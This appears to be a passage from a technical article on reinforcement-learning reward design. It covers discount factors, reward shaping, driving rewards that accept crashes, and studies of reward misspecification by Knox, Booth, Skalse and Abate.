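In the fixed-length episode, the two delivery times give equal returns and both beat the crash, whichever constant the designer adds. With early termination, subtracting 0.1 makes crashing better than delivering at step 60, while adding 0.1 makes the latest delivery the best outcome. Hu and Ma subtracted a constant from their traffic controllers' rewards, which doesn't change the best policy if every simulation has the same number of decisions.

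### When waiting pays better than finishing

A positive reward for every active step can make an agent postpone completing its task. Suppose each active step gives a reward of 0.1, and completing the task gives 5 and ends the episode. Finishing now yields 5. Waiting one step and then finishing yields 0.1 + 5γ, which is more than 5 whenever γ is above 0.98. Waiting forever yields 0.1/(1−γ), which also exceeds 5 whenever γ is above 0.98.

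With a horizon of 60 steps and γ = 0.99, finishing at step 1 has a return of 5, while waiting until step 60 has a return of 7.24. At γ = 0.95, waiting has a return of 2.15, so the agent finishes at once. Raising γ towards one therefore encourages the agent to delay finishing here, although it protects completions when they are the only source of reward.

If each active step gives a reward of b and completion gives R, the agent gains by delaying completion when b is greater than (1−γ)R. At γ = 1, any positive b is enough. The designer can remove this incentive by continuing to give b until the horizon, even after the agent finishes, or by rewarding only completion.

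Rewards for progress can have a similar effect. In an example from Knox, an agent on a grid earns 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. If it starts 10 steps away, going straight there earns 10. If it moves back and forth and arrives at step 60, it makes 35 moves towards the goal and earns 35. Discounting doesn't reliably prevent this. From one step away, retreating, returning and then finishing earns γ + γ², which is more than the 1 for finishing immediately whenever γ is above about 0.618.

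### Shaping without changing the objective

Designers reward progress because an agent that has never reached the goal has nothing else to learn from. Extra rewards for this purpose are known as reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it using a potential Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

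$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. The potential might be higher for states closer to the goal, so that the agent gets immediate feedback for approaching it.

The extra rewards cancel in the return, much as the completion counts did at γ = 1. The first one contributes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂). The two terms with Φ(s₂) add up to zero, and the same happens for every later state except the last. If the episode ends after T steps, the extra rewards add up to

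$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₁) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount.

The cancellation works only if the formula uses the task's discount factor, γ. If the designer uses a different value, γ′, each step leaves an extra reward of (γ′−γ)Φ(s′). Suppose the agent's γ is 0.99 and its current state has a potential of 10. Finishing earns 5 and leads to a final state with a potential of zero.

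| Rewards | Finish now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5 | 0 |
| Shaping with 0.99 | −5 | −10 |
| Shaping with 1 | −5 | 0 |

The correct formula lowers both returns by 10. With γ′ = 1, the agent avoids the loss of potential by waiting, so it never finishes. A designer who changes γ during tuning therefore has to change the shaping formula too.

The potential at final states needs equal care. Knox's slides describe a drive in which a car earns 1 for progress at each of four steps and then loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. At γ = 1, the progress rewards correspond to a potential that rises from 0 to 4. If the designer sets the potential to zero at every ending, the crash also subtracts those 4 units, and the total for the drive becomes −1. Reaching the destination subtracts them too, so the car needs a separate reward for arriving. If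 a time limit is part of the task, the potential also has to be zero when time runs out.

Adding a constant C to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping. If every state has the potential −C/(1−γ), the shaping formula gives C at each step. In a discounted task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best. When the agent can end the episode early, the constant can change which policy is best, because the final state's potential is no longer zero, as shaping requires.

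Skalse and Abate prove that only three kinds of reward change, alone or in combination, preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. These are potential-based shaping with the task's γ, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Shaping that preserves the ranking therefore can't make an agent hurry if its original objective doesn't reward speed.

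### A check before training

Before training an agent, a designer can calculate how much reliability an objective would trade for speed. For example, a robot can take a careful route that always delivers its parcel at step 50, or a quick route that either delivers it or fails at step 10. The table shows the quick route's success rate at which the two routes tie. The agent prefers the quick route at any higher rate.

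| Objective | Success rate at which the routes tie |
|---|---|
| Completion reward, γ = 1 | 100% |
| Completion reward, γ = 0.99975 | 99% |
| Completion reward, γ = 0.99 | 67% |
| Completion reward of 1, step cost of 0.00025, failure ends the episode | 99% |
| Completion reward of 1, step cost of 0.01, failure ends the episode | 60% |
| Least total time, failure counts as 60 steps | 20% |
| Most deliveries per hour, next parcel available at once | 20% |

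A designer who would give up at most one parcel in a hundred to save 40 steps can reject four of these seven objectives. The designer can also use this trade-off to set the parameters. With a completion reward and no step cost, γ^40 must equal 0.99, so γ is about 0.99975. With a step cost c, 40c must equal 0.01, so c is 0.00025. The designer should repeat the calculation for the longest delay and the smallest loss of completions that matter.

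Knox recommends a simpler check, which is to calculate how far in the future a reward must be for its weight to fall to 10 percent. With steps of a tenth of a second, that delay is 23 seconds at γ = 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes at γ = 0.999. For a traffic controller that acts once a minute at γ = 0.95, it is 45 minutes.

These calculations should use the task's discount factor, which Knox distinguishes from the training algorithm's. He advises designers to leave every task that ends undiscounted, because people don't discount exponentially when they judge outcomes and an undiscounted return is easier to understand. For example, with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the expected return is minus the average time to reach it. This advice is sensible if the designer puts the value of speed into the reward, but then they also have to decide how heavily to penalise failure. If the algorithm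 uses a lower γ, it's worth repeating the calculation at that value, since training may push the agent towards a trade-off the designer has rejected.

### Driving rewards that accept crashes

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. In seven of those nine, crashing had a higher return than staying parked.

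Most people would rather leave the car parked, so this comparison exposes an error in the reward without training an agent. To find subtler errors, Knox and colleagues calculated each reward's indifference point, the success rate at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked. The indifference point is a success rate of five in six, or one crash every six trips. For staying parked to score higher at any crash rate above one in 10,000, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000.

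None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it would be unfair to judge it by real-world standards. The researchers calculated the returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting makes a crash look even better when the car earns progress rewards before it.

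The same method shows how much collision risk a reward accepts in exchange for speed. A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, which Knox quotes in his slides, gives the car 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. A successful crossing scores 11 more than a collision, and waiting 10 steps loses 0.1. A car maximising this reward will therefore go now rather than wait 10 steps if going now adds less than about 0.9 percentage points to the risk of a collision. That is too much risk to accept on a public road for so little time saved, even though this reward was one of the two that ranked the parked car above the crash.

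One objection is that a large crash penalty might teach an untrained agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The smaller, temporary penalty is then a training aid rather than part of the objective.

Thirteen of the 19 papers included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. The researchers examined ten papers closely, including eight of those 13. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policies. Only one of the ten fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a step. A reader needs all four to calculate how the objective trades speed against success.

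### What trial and error does to a reward

Designers usually adjust a reward after watching what the trained agent does. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners about how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92 percent said they had used trial and error.

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works at one discount factor also works at another. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

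The researchers trained ten agents with each of 5,196 reward functions at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked the functions at each γ by the agents' total score during training. The ranking at γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to the other two, with a correlation of 0.07 with the ranking at 0.8 and 0.04 with the ranking at 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In a follow-up with 1,000 trials at each setting, agents trained with one reward function averaged a total score of about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

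The total score includes the early part of training, so the rankings reflect how quickly the agents learned as well as what the rewards encouraged them to do. Either way, a reward tuned at one γ may be a poor choice at another, so a designer who raises γ to protect completions should also recheck the reward.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, design rewards for the same game. The simple score would have worked as a reward, but 97 percent of them added shaping. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least some layouts of the grid.

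One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These numbers seem reasonable as ratings of each situation, but the best policy under them is to drink forever and never eat, because the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water. This is the earlier problem of waiting for a steady reward. Most participants (83 percent) chose rewards by rating how good each situation was, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. The evidence comes from one small game and hour-long sessions, but the game was simple enough that participants could have calculated the returns of both behaviours.

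### Inferring the value of speed from behaviour

A designer who can't say how much speed is worth might try to infer its value from an expert's decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, but it requires an assumption about how the expert discounts the future.

Suppose the expert values all ten trips equally and has a discount factor of 0.99, so they choose the quick plan, which abandons two trips. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 1, and that a trip's value doesn't depend on when it finishes, has to conclude that the two abandoned trips have zero or negative value. An agent trained on that inferred reward would have no reason to complete them, even if doing so took no extra time.

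Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed γ is wrong, the standard methods can't guarantee a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward, except in environments where actions make no difference. The proof covers methods that can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. These include the most common methods.

The guarantee can still hold if the observer already knows enough about the reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward that is nonzero for only one transition between states. They say the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, but this isn't true in general when outcomes are random, as the robot's choice between the quick and careful routes shows.

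The 2022 proof concerns exact agreement between optimal policies. According to the paper, a small error in γ should produce similar, though not identical, policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one, using a distance that is zero only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumptions, which can include the discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

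The designer can limit this risk by repeating the inference with several plausible discount factors. If the expert's apparent willingness to abandon trips changes with γ, the designer can't tell from the demonstrations alone how much speed is worth. The designer can then ask the expert how many completions they would give up to save a given amount of time.
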